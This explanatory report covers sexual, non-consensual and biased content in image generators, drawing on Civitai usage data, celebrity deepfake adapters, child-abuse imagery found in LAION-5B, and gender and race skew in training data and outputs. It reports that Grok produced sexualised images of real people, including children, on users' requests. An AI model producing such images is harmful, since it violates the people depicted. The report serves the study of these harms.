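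Zheng and colleagues studied 6.8 million pictures from Artbreeder, an art website, made between July 2022 and May 2024. About three quarters came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. An automatic detector found a "substantial amount" of potentially NSFW material in these pictures too, but the test on DiffusionDB showed that such detectors make many mistakes.

The records for Midjourney are more limited. Xie and colleagues analysed a log of about 250,000 messages from its Discord community, posted between June 20 and July 17, 2022. Most of that period was before the service opened to the public. After removing duplicates, they had 145,074 prompts from 1,665 people, half of whom had written 12 or fewer. None of the 20 most frequent terms is sexual; they include "detailed", "cinematic" and "realistic".

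*JourneyDB* (2023), a larger collection of Midjourney pictures, also came from a public Discord channel. There seems to be no comparable figure for the share of Midjourney pictures that are sexual, and one calculated from these collections would mostly measure how well the company's filter worked. For example, *JourneyBench* (2024), a set of test questions about Midjourney pictures, describes the company's filter as the first stage in keeping offensive pictures out. People then checked the pictures that passed.

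### Sexual pictures on Civitai

Use looks very different on Civitai, where people share fine-tuned variants and the images they make with them. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, analysed the records of 40.6 million images posted there. The share that Civitai had rated NSFW rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. An earlier study they cite found 56% in October 2023 and 73% in April 2024, so the rise was steady.

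The 80% is the share of pictures counted as NSFW, which is a broader category than pornography. Civitai rates pictures on five levels, loosely modelled on American film ratings, and when Wagner and Cetinic compare men with women, they count everything above the lowest level as NSFW. If the 80% follows the same rule, it includes pictures that would be acceptable in a film for teenagers. The ratings also come partly from automatic classifiers, which tend to mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men.

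People who want sexual pictures also have good reason to use Civitai, because Midjourney forbids such pictures, while almost any service will do for a mood board. Civitai also lets users reward each other with a virtual currency, and earlier research found that NSFW pictures on the site received more reactions. The 80% figure therefore shows what one large community chose to display and is weak evidence about the average user of Stable Diffusion.

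In a sample of 40,636 of these pictures, a classifier identified 29,073 people, with about six women for every man. Of the pictures of women, 85.4% were rated above the lowest level, compared with 73.7% of the pictures of men. The classifier estimated an average age of 24 for the women and 31 for the men. Errors in the ratings could explain part of the 12-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain the six-to-one ratio.

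Many users probably wanted pictures of women, but the variants themselves also push in this direction. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded complete models on Civitai the prompts "woman" and "man", with the same starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The contrast was weaker in the official versions 1.5 and XL. The test is too small to give a rate, but it agrees with the results of Giakoumoglou and colleagues, who found that the two community variants they tested produced far more sexual pictures than the official models.

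### Variants that depict real people

A fine-tuned variant that depicts a real person is usually an adapter, a small file that modifies a larger model. Other people can download the adapter and make as many pictures of the person as they like.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 variants on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 adapters with Civitai's own "person of interest" flag, 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts are close, which makes the total fairly reliable for Civitai, although it excludes unlabelled and privately shared variants.

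The figure of 96% women comes from a separate part of the study. Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, the competing open model from Black Forest Labs. They left out variants with few downloads, then judged from names and descriptions whether each one depicted a real person, and found 2,081 that did.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
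|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Variants that depict a real person | 810 (7.4%) | 1,271 (29.2%) |
| Share of those that depict a woman | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Downloads of real-person variants on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

These 2,081 are not a random sample of the 34,439, but the 100 most downloaded variants in the larger group were just as lopsided, with 97 depicting women.

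The table also shows that Flux's real-person variants had almost as many downloads on Civitai as Stable Diffusion's by the end of 2024, though Black Forest Labs released Flux only that August, two years after Stable Diffusion came out. Better safeguards in Stable Diffusion alone would therefore no longer address most of the problem. Uploads of real-person variants rose sharply in the month Flux was released, so it may have made convincing likenesses easier to produce.

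A variant that depicts a real person may not be sexual, and a download does not show what someone did with it. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, which gave creators a reason to hide a variant's purpose. Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons. Their study shows that the tools were easy to get, but it did not measure how many non-consensual intimate images people made with them.

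The people depicted were mainly actors and musicians, but not all were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Some creators needed only 20 photographs to train a variant, and many private individuals have posted that many. The variants came from 2,804 accounts. Almost half had uploaded a single celebrity variant, while one had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could slow the supply by banning the most active accounts.

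At the time of the study, Civitai's rules forbade "mature or suggestive" pictures of real people but did not clearly forbid a variant that could make them, as long as the example pictures on its page were innocent. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content about people without their consent, but seemed to act mainly after complaints.

Civitai closed the gap in May 2025 by banning all content that depicts real people. According to Wagner and Cetinic, its announcement focused more on complying with new laws than on the harm to the people depicted. Payment firms were also pressuring the site, and its card processor stopped serving it that month because of its adult content.

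The ban did not remove the files that people had already downloaded. Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation that found users had moved about 5,000 of the banned variants to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues, using a narrower search, had found only 197 real-person variants there in December 2024.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-made images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. In 2025 the IWF found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024.

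Analysts counted only what they found and confirmed, so these numbers are minimums. An unknown share of the increase from 13 to 3,440 may come from better searching rather than new material, but better searching alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. The 2023 report stressed that offenders could legally download the software they needed and use it offline, where no company could detect them. This is true of Stable Diffusion and other open models but not of Midjourney.

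The IWF said people had also used a hosted tool, the Grok app, to make sexual imagery of children, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Grok is the AI assistant built into the social network X.

Sites that share models can block some of this. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported stopping 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and removing five to ten models a month. Wagner and Cetinic examined the training captions they could extract from popular models on the site, and found that about 5.6% of these models had keywords that usually refer to sexualised minors. Software had often written the captions using an anime website's vocabulary, so the keywords do not prove what the training pictures showed.

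### Rules on a server and on a private computer

Midjourney's community guidelines forbid adult content and gore. The company can refuse prompts and suspend accounts that break this rule, but Yang and colleagues still generated some pornographic pictures with prompts that avoided openly sexual words.

Stability AI long had a looser policy, and the licence for the first versions of Stable Diffusion did not forbid pornography as such. On July 31, 2025, the company changed its acceptable use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content in general, including sexual acts between fictional adults. It can apply this rule to its own online services and to business customers who need to stay on good terms with it.

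The rule does little about copies on private computers, whose owners can remove the safety checker or add an adapter trained on pornography. Many people also still use models older than the policy. In January 2025, more than half of the 30 most downloaded adapters on Civitai were made for version 1.5, which dates from 2022. One of the 30, with 363,060 downloads, had a name that refers to undressing people in photographs. All of these files would still work if the next model had a stricter licence.

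A company that hosts a model can block such pictures, but it doesn't always do so. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million pictures made in that period (65%) were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women. X restricted the feature on January 14, but Grok continued to make such pictures. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations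 from February and March in which Grok had made a picture. In about 3% of them, Grok had sexualised a real person without consent. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, and 23% were private individuals. The fall from 65% to 3% overstates the improvement, because the later study counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked Grok to sexualise a real person and Grok did so.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU,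 2026). In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

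## What examinations of the training images found

Usage records are not enough to fully separate what users asked for from what the model tends to draw anyway. Those tendencies come from training, and early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of captioned images. It has 2.32 billion entries with English captions, 2.26 billion with captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion whose captions belong to no particular language, such as the names of places or products. Looking at one image a second without a break would take 185 years, so researchers rely on software and samples.

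### How to search billions of web addresses

Each entry in the list gives a picture's web address, caption and size, along with estimates from LAION's software, such as the chance that the picture is sexual. The easiest way to examine the list is to search the captions for particular words, which doesn't require the pictures themselves. But such a search misses anything the captions leave out, and it counts captions that use a word in another sense.

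To find out what the pictures show, researchers have to download them and run classifiers on them, but many of the links no longer work. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a copy of LAION's earlier, smaller list they had collected in September 2022, when 91% of the pictures were still available. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million addresses from the larger list and could download only 46% of the pictures. If news photographs disappear faster than shop pictures, for example, the surviving pictures no longer represent what the models learned from.

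Researchers need another method to find illegal images, because most of those in the United States may not legally view them. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from known abuse images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays similar when somebody resizes or recompresses an image, so it can also find altered copies. Neither kind of hash can identify an image that no organisation has catalogued.

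To find out how often any of this software is wrong, people have to check a sample by hand.

### Who appears in the pictures

Girrbach and colleagues made by far the largest count. A detection program drew a box around every person it found in LAION-400M. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people did not reliably agree on the gender of people shown that small. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures, about 29% of the pictures in their copy of the dataset.

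They then trained their own classifiers to label these people. For gender, they used three image-reading AI models to label 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had agreed on, and trained the classifier on most of them. The procedure for race was similar, with seven groups and an "unclear" label, but started from pictures whose captions contained words associated with each group, such as country names.

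The classifier labelled 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, so men made up about 55% of those with a gender label. The rest were unclear, or their boxes contained people of both genders. The classifier labelled about 28% of everyone detected as white, roughly four times as many as it labelled as Black, the next largest group. It found no clear sign of race for more than half of the people, so white people made up at least 55% of those with a race label.

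The captions differed between groups more than these totals suggest. Girrbach and colleagues took 63 words related to crime, found the pictures whose captions contained any of them, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its share overall:

Δ = (share among pictures with a crime word) / (usual share) − 1

| Group, as perceived | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
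| Men | +57% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern therefore had about three times their usual share. Men are slightly more than half of the people in pictures that show only one gender, so a 57% increase means that they appear in roughly four-fifths of such pictures with a crime word.

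The search counts a victim, a judge or an actor in a crime film if the caption contains one of the words, so these figures do not show how often a caption calls the person in the picture a criminal. Some of the association probably comes from what newspapers cover. A model trained on the pictures could still learn to connect the words with the type of face.

The researchers also measured the captions' tone and found a pattern similar to the one for crime words. Among captions that were not neutral, they rated 40% of the ones for people perceived as Middle Eastern as negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women.

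Girrbach and colleagues also looked for topics that were unusually common for each combination of gender and race. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. This is less direct evidence about the web, because the study used descriptions that another AI model wrote for each person instead of the original captions, and that model may have added its own associations.

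### How far to trust the labels

The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its test pictures and the race classifier on 87.4%. Both figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy. The test pictures came from the same selection as the training pictures, which favoured cases where three models agreed, and those models also supplied the answers counted as correct. On two other annotated collections, the gender classifier's accuracy was 95% and 90%.

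The better test used 648 pictures that two people labelled independently. Neither person chose "woman" where the classifier had chosen "man", or the reverse. The disagreements were over people whose gender the classifier had labelled, sometimes from their clothes alone, but a human considered unclear. DeepFace, by contrast, labelled about half of the women in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as men.

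For race, Girrbach and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.654 with each other and an average of 0.638 with the classifier. If all the raters used the eight labels about equally often, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and the two people would have agreed with each other on about 70% of the pictures and with the classifier on about 68%.

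The classifier is therefore almost as good as a second human rater, who would still change about three labels in ten. People disagreed most about who was white, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Totals for the small groups are the least certain, because labelling even a small share of white people as Middle Eastern could greatly enlarge the Middle Eastern group.

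Random mistakes of this kind would make the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words look weaker than it is, because they would mix in people with a weaker link. But mistakes that depend on the setting could make it look stronger. The race classifier was trained on pictures that the researchers had found through country-related words, and many of those may have been news photographs. If it learned to label soldiers in deserts as Middle Eastern, it would apply that label too often in pictures whose captions mention violence. A tripling is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the exact figure of 206% could easily be wrong.

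### The same question for LAION-5B

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues examined the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B, using the cleaned version that LAION released in 2024. The pictures they could download contained 79,902 faces of at least 48 by 48 pixels. They ran two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on every face.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-5B, FairFace | LAION-5B, DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|
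| What the researchers counted | 199.9 million people | 79,902 faces | The same faces |
| Men, among those with a gender label | 55% | 57% to 61% | More than 70% |
| White people, among those with a race label | At least 55% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% |

The study's margin of error, about half a percentage point, covers only sampling error. The two classifiers differ by ten points or more on the same faces. Tests on generated pictures suggest that FairFace is closer to the truth. DeepFace would have to mislabel only about three in ten women as men to report 70% men in a set that is 57% men.

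FairFace also classifies some women as men. Correcting for the error rates that Lyu and colleagues measured on generated pictures would put the share of men at about 52% in the English part and 57% in the multilingual part. This correction is rough because most of these faces come from real photographs, but it suggests that men may outnumber women only slightly overall in the English part. It does not affect the large white majority, which both studies found using different classifiers.

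The faces also differed by age and expression. Women were overrepresented among people under 30 according to FairFace, and under 40 according to DeepFace, while men were overrepresented above those ages. To measure such links, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used Ducher's Z. For a positive link it is

Z = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (largest possible overlap − overlap expected by chance)

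A score of 0 means no link and 1 means the strongest possible link. Men and anger scored 0.42. Since men were about 59% of all the faces, this implies they were about 76% of the angry ones. Women and happiness scored 0.19. Earlier audits had found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 depict women as younger and happier than men, and the same pattern evidently exists in LAION-5B. However, the emotion classifier is only 66.4% accurate on its own test set, and it may have learned the same stereotype about angry men.

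The multilingual part of the training images was not much more varied than the English part. It had slightly more racial variety and more older people, but a larger majority of men. Training on it instead would probably have made little difference, at least to who appears in the generated images.

### Sexual pictures in innocent searches

The first examination of LAION's sexual content came out before Stable Diffusion existed. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, used LAION's search page for LAION-400M to look up ordinary words, many of them connected with women or nationality, including "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and "abuela", the Spanish word for grandmother. Each of these searches returned pictures from pornographic websites. Some of their results showed rape, and others were doctored pictures of female celebrities.

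The search page could have caused this result, because it used CLIP to decide which pictures matched a word. If CLIP associates "Latina" with pornography, it will put pornographic pictures first even if they are a tiny share of the pictures with that word. To test this, Birhane and colleagues took every entry whose caption contained one of three words and checked whether its caption or web address also contained a term such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot".

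| Word in caption | Entries | Entries with a listed term | Of these, flagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 273 |

The percentages probably overstate the amount of pornography. The researchers describe the check as a simple test of whether a term was present. If it also matched parts of words, "hot" would have caught every address containing "photo" or "hotel". "Adult" could refer to the size of a nun costume. The table doesn't include an ordinary word, such as "teacher", to show how many false matches to expect.

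LAION's flag rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspicious "Desi" entries as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the flag was unreliable, but many of those entries may have been harmless. The results for "Latina" do support Birhane and colleagues, since the flag marked at least 2.4% of those entries as NSFW, while LAION had put the rate for the whole list below 1%.

Birhane and colleagues also showed how filtering with CLIP could worsen the dataset's captions. LAION-400M kept a picture only if CLIP gave its caption a similarity score of at least 0.3. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, a caption describing an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one describing a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would have rejected the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. The researchers wrote both captions themselves to illustrate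 the problem, so the example does not show how often it happened.

In 2024, LAION chose a cutoff that would remove most of the sexual pictures from LAION-5B. After looking at samples, it settled on 0.45 on its classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and about 3% of the entries, or 176 million, scored above that. LAION had reported that the classifier was right on 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled pictures. An error rate of 3.9% across the whole dataset would mean more mistakes than there are flagged pictures, so the true share of sexual pictures could differ a good deal from 3%.

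### Hateful captions in a larger list

LAION's builders hoped that a larger collection would produce better models. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested whether a larger collection also contained a larger share of hateful text. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, and used a program to rate each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They counted a caption toward that share if any of the three ratings was above 0.5.

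The share rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, an increase of about 15%. The paper reports a more cautious 12%, based on the top of the margin of error for the smaller list and the bottom of the margin for the larger one. Applied to all the English captions, the higher rate amounts to about 8 million captions.

The increase is too large to be chance, but the list's size may not be the cause. LAION had also lowered the minimum CLIP score for captions from 0.3 to 0.28, and it may have drawn on worse parts of the web archive, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Two lists are too few to separate these explanations.

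The program's hatefulness scores are also debatable. One of the paper's examples, a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, scored 0.902 out of 1. Some readers would agree that the headline is hateful, while others would call it partisan. The study doesn't report an error rate from checking captions of this kind by hand. Because the program flagged only three captions in a thousand, even a very low rate of false alarms could account for many of them.

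Filtering out sexual pictures would leave most of the hateful captions in the training data. Among pictures that LAION's classifier labeled NSFW, 6.25% had captions that the program rated as hateful, compared with 0.24% of the others. But the others are so much more numerous that, by the study's figures, they account for about two-thirds of the hateful captions.

### Child abuse images

Researchers had suspected that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online harms, began looking for them in September 2023. He published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

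Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that his team worked without ever downloading or looking at the suspected images themselves.

1. They selected the entries that LAION's classifier rated most likely to be sexual and sent the web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images by perceptual hash.
2. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could rule out false alarms.
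3. They used the CLIP vectors of the confirmed images to find similar entries elsewhere in the list, and ran those through PhotoDNA too.
4. They used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and sent the likeliest ones to the Canadian centre.
5. They compared the exact hashes stored with LAION's entries against a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This could find images whose links were dead, but only exact copies.

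In the third step, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one part of the list led to 2,773 similar entries, of which 1,954 still had a working link. PhotoDNA recognised 88 of these as abuse images. Only 43 of the 88 were distinct, and some appeared as many as eight times. Repetition is a concern because a model is more likely to reproduce an image it has been trained on many times.

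The team found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Some of the images came from ordinary platforms such as Reddit, Twitter and WordPress. The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is only about half a percent of the list, but the result can't be scaled up to the whole list because the team had picked the entries most likely to be illegal.

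In his report, Thiel calls the count a significant undercount. About 30% of the addresses his team checked no longer worked, and links to abuse images probably disappear faster than others. He told Hendrix that the true number was likely at least 30% higher, and that his gut feeling was that it was two to five times what the team had found.

LAION withdrew both LAION-5B and LAION-400M on December 19, 2023. It had tried to filter out illegal material before releasing them, partly with keywords. Thiel objected that some of the keywords made little sense, since people who post abuse images seldom label them "underaged". He said comparing the images with existing hash databases would have caught all the known abuse images. LAION complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months.

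### The cleaned list

On August 30, 2024, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B. LAION had compared the hashes of the original pictures with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation and 3,114 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 matching links.

Deleting only those links would have let anyone with the old list compare the two versions and find the addresses of the abuse images, so LAION removed many harmless entries as well. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a very high NSFW score and suspicious words in the caption. The "research-safe" version leaves out the 176 million with a score above the lower cutoff of 0.45.

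LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and says this figure refutes claims of many thousands. Many of those links were probably dead by 2024, as LAION says. But 2,236 is not an upper bound on all the links to abuse images in the list, because exact hashes miss altered copies and no database contains every abuse image.

LAION's own figures show how much its method could miss. The Canadian centre's hashes produced 1,129 matches and the Internet Watch Foundation's produced 18. Even if these two sets of matches did not overlap, at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links, nearly half, matched only Thiel's hashes. Exact comparison with the two large databases would have missed them. Re-LAION is much safer than the old list in this respect, but it excludes only the links that these organisations could identify by July 2024.

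### How close the lists are to the actual training data

None of these examinations covered the exact set of pictures used to train any version of Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues labelled LAION-400M, a separate, smaller list that LAION released in 2021. The selections of large, "aesthetic" pictures used in version 1's later training could easily contain more fashion portraits and fewer police photographs than the full list they came from. LAION-400M is probably still a reasonable stand-in, since LAION built both lists in much the same way, and the researchers' labels predict a good deal of the gender skew in versions 1.1 and 1.4.

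The same uncertainty applies to the abuse images. Of the 1,714 links that matched Thiel's hashes, 788 were in the English part, where version 1's training began. Stability AI told 404 Media that it had trained its models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and that Runway, not Stability AI, had released version 1.5. The Register notes that the company did not say whether the filtered part contained any of the illegal images. Thiel's report says that the images probably influenced the models' output, but not necessarily by much, because a model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Runway later removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

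The developers have not disclosed lists of the images used to train Stable Diffusion XL and later versions, or any version of Midjourney, so outsiders cannot search them. Thiel's team scanned only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) points out that other public collections may also contain abuse images. Thiel suspects the same of the private collections used to train commercial systems.

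## Tests of whether the training images explain the outputs

The mix of people in LAION-5B and the mix in Stable Diffusion's pictures are skewed in similar ways. This suggests that the training images contribute to the skew in the output, but it does not show how much of it they caused, or whether the model exaggerated what it learned. To find out, researchers have to compare the generated pictures with the relevant training pictures, or change the training pictures and see how the output changes.

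### Amplification shrinks when captions match prompts

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training images with the outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they randomly sampled 500 images whose captions mention the job from the English part of LAION-5B. They also generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They used CLIP to label the people in both sets as men or women, and kept only images with a single face and a confident label.

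They measured amplification by how much further the generated pictures are from an even split than the training pictures:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. Women made up about 10% of the generated engineers and 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, so

A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points

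Smith and colleagues use this drop from 25% to 10% as their example of amplification. Seshadri and colleagues argue that the comparison is misleading because caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A model can learn from such captions that "female mechanic" means a woman and that "mechanic" alone nearly always means a man.

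The test prompts don't state a gender, so it is fairer to compare their outputs with training pictures whose captions don't state one either. For engineers, women appear in only 10% of those pictures, compared with 40% of the pictures whose captions do state a gender. With T = 10, the formula gives 40 − 40 = 0, which means no amplification.

Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A LAION caption with the word "president" may refer to the head of a business association or a basketball team, while the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" usually produces an image of a head of state. To reduce such mismatches, Seshadri and colleagues used a language model to find the 500 captions for each job that were closest in wording and meaning to the prompt. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points.

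| Training pictures used for comparison | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that mentions the job | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only the captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing dissimilar texts. The researchers selected captions by their wording, without looking at who was in the pictures, so the gap was not guaranteed to shrink. This weakens the objection that anyone who keeps narrowing the training set will eventually find a part of it that matches the output.

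The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt. With both restrictions, version 1.4's amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone. For two of the four prompts, the amplification was too small to distinguish from zero. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that subtler mismatches explain some of what remains, but they did not show this.

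The measure also misses some changes, because the researchers left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training pictures and towards the other in the output. For example, they would exclude a job if women made up 55% of the people in its training pictures and 20% of those in its generated pictures. Luccioni and colleagues found that jobs with about as many women as men came out at least two-thirds male, so some of the omitted jobs may have shifted a great deal.

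Choosing the training pictures differently can change the answer. According to Seshadri and colleagues, Friedrich and colleagues selected pictures by how well they matched the prompt, without using the captions, and concluded that Stable Diffusion does amplify stereotypes.

### Using the captions as prompts

Seshadri and colleagues also removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts and generating ten pictures per caption. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. It was bound to be small, because about 60% of the captions state a gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, the average was 2.05 points, which is low but statistically different from zero.

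There are two reasons for some caution even about the 2.05 figure. Many of these captions contain other clues to gender, such as a beard or a dress, which leave less for the model to determine. Averaging over hundreds of captions can also hide exaggeration. For example, if one caption goes with a woman in 80% of cases and another in 20%, a model that always drew a woman for the first and a man for the second would exaggerate both, but the overall share of women would still be 50%.

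*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) also tested Stable Diffusion with real captions, taken from a different collection of web pictures. When a caption used a general word such as "person", the model tended to draw white men. So the output can differ from the original pictures even when the prompts are real captions, at least when those captions don't describe the person's appearance.

### Why the skew still matters to users

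Correcting for captions doesn't change what users see. About nine in ten pictures generated for "engineer" still show men, whether the model exaggerated the skew in its training data or copied the part of the data that resembles the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues accept this, and note that preserving the skew may be undesirable too. Users write longer prompts than auditors do, but much of the added text describes style and doesn't specify the engineer's gender.

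The correction matters more to developers because it affects which remedy will work. A developer who sees that women make up 25% of the engineers in the training data might add thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer". If the model treats "female engineer" and "engineer" as different requests, this could do little for people who type only "engineer". Removing "female" from some captions might work better. Seshadri and colleagues similarly suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble the prompts people actually use.

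Their result also does not rule out that the outputs are more skewed than the actual workforce, because the training images may already be more skewed.

### Predicting the skew from LAION's captions

Sixty-two occupations are too few to establish how closely the model follows its data in general. Girrbach and colleagues used their labels for LAION-400M to test thousands of words for kinds of people, including "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the pictures that had it in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated 100 pictures per word with each of versions 1.1 and 1.4, for a total of 742,000, and calculated the same share for those.

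They plotted one share against the other and fitted a straight line. The line explained 64% of the variance for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. This measure, called R², is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the share of women in the generated pictures for word i, ŷᵢ is the share the line predicts, and ȳ is the average over all words. An R² of 1 means that every word falls exactly on the line. An R² of 0 means that the line predicts no better than guessing the average every time.

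With an R² of 0.64, the squared error is 36% of what it would be from guessing the average, so the typical error is √0.36, or 60%, as large. If the words typically differed from the average by 30 percentage points, the line would typically miss by 18. The counts in LAION are a good guide to whether a word produces mostly men or mostly women, but they predict the result for any one word only roughly.

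Girrbach and colleagues summarize this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. That figure is an R², which measures how closely a straight line fits the relationship between the training pictures and the output, not how much of the bias the data cause and how much the model adds. R² can therefore be high even when the model strongly amplifies the bias. Suppose three words have 30%, 50% and 70% women in the training pictures, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the output. A straight line fits these perfectly, so R² is 1, although women's share is 20 points lower in the output for every word.

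The unexplained 36% is not a measure of amplification either. Some of it is noise, since 100 pictures per word give a margin of error of up to ten points. Some may come from using LAION-400M instead of the larger list the developers used. Girrbach and colleagues also counted captions that state a gender, although Seshadri and colleagues had shown that including them is misleading for prompts that don't state one. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised R² by only one to three points. The researchers suggest that indirect links may matter more, such as when a word often appears beside another word associated with men.

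The fit does not prove that LAION caused the skew in the outputs, because something else could have skewed both. Other large collections of web pictures probably show mostly male sailors too, so counts from LAION might predict the output of a model that had never used it. Girrbach and colleagues' results for CLIP leave this possibility open. They tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, and in one of them the line explained between 57% and 71% of the variance, depending on the test pictures. The fit for Stable Diffusion, which learned from a different, larger list, falls in the middle of that range. Either LAION-400M is a very good stand-in for the larger list, or its counts describe the web in general. Running the same test on a model trained on unrelated pictures would help to separate these explanations.

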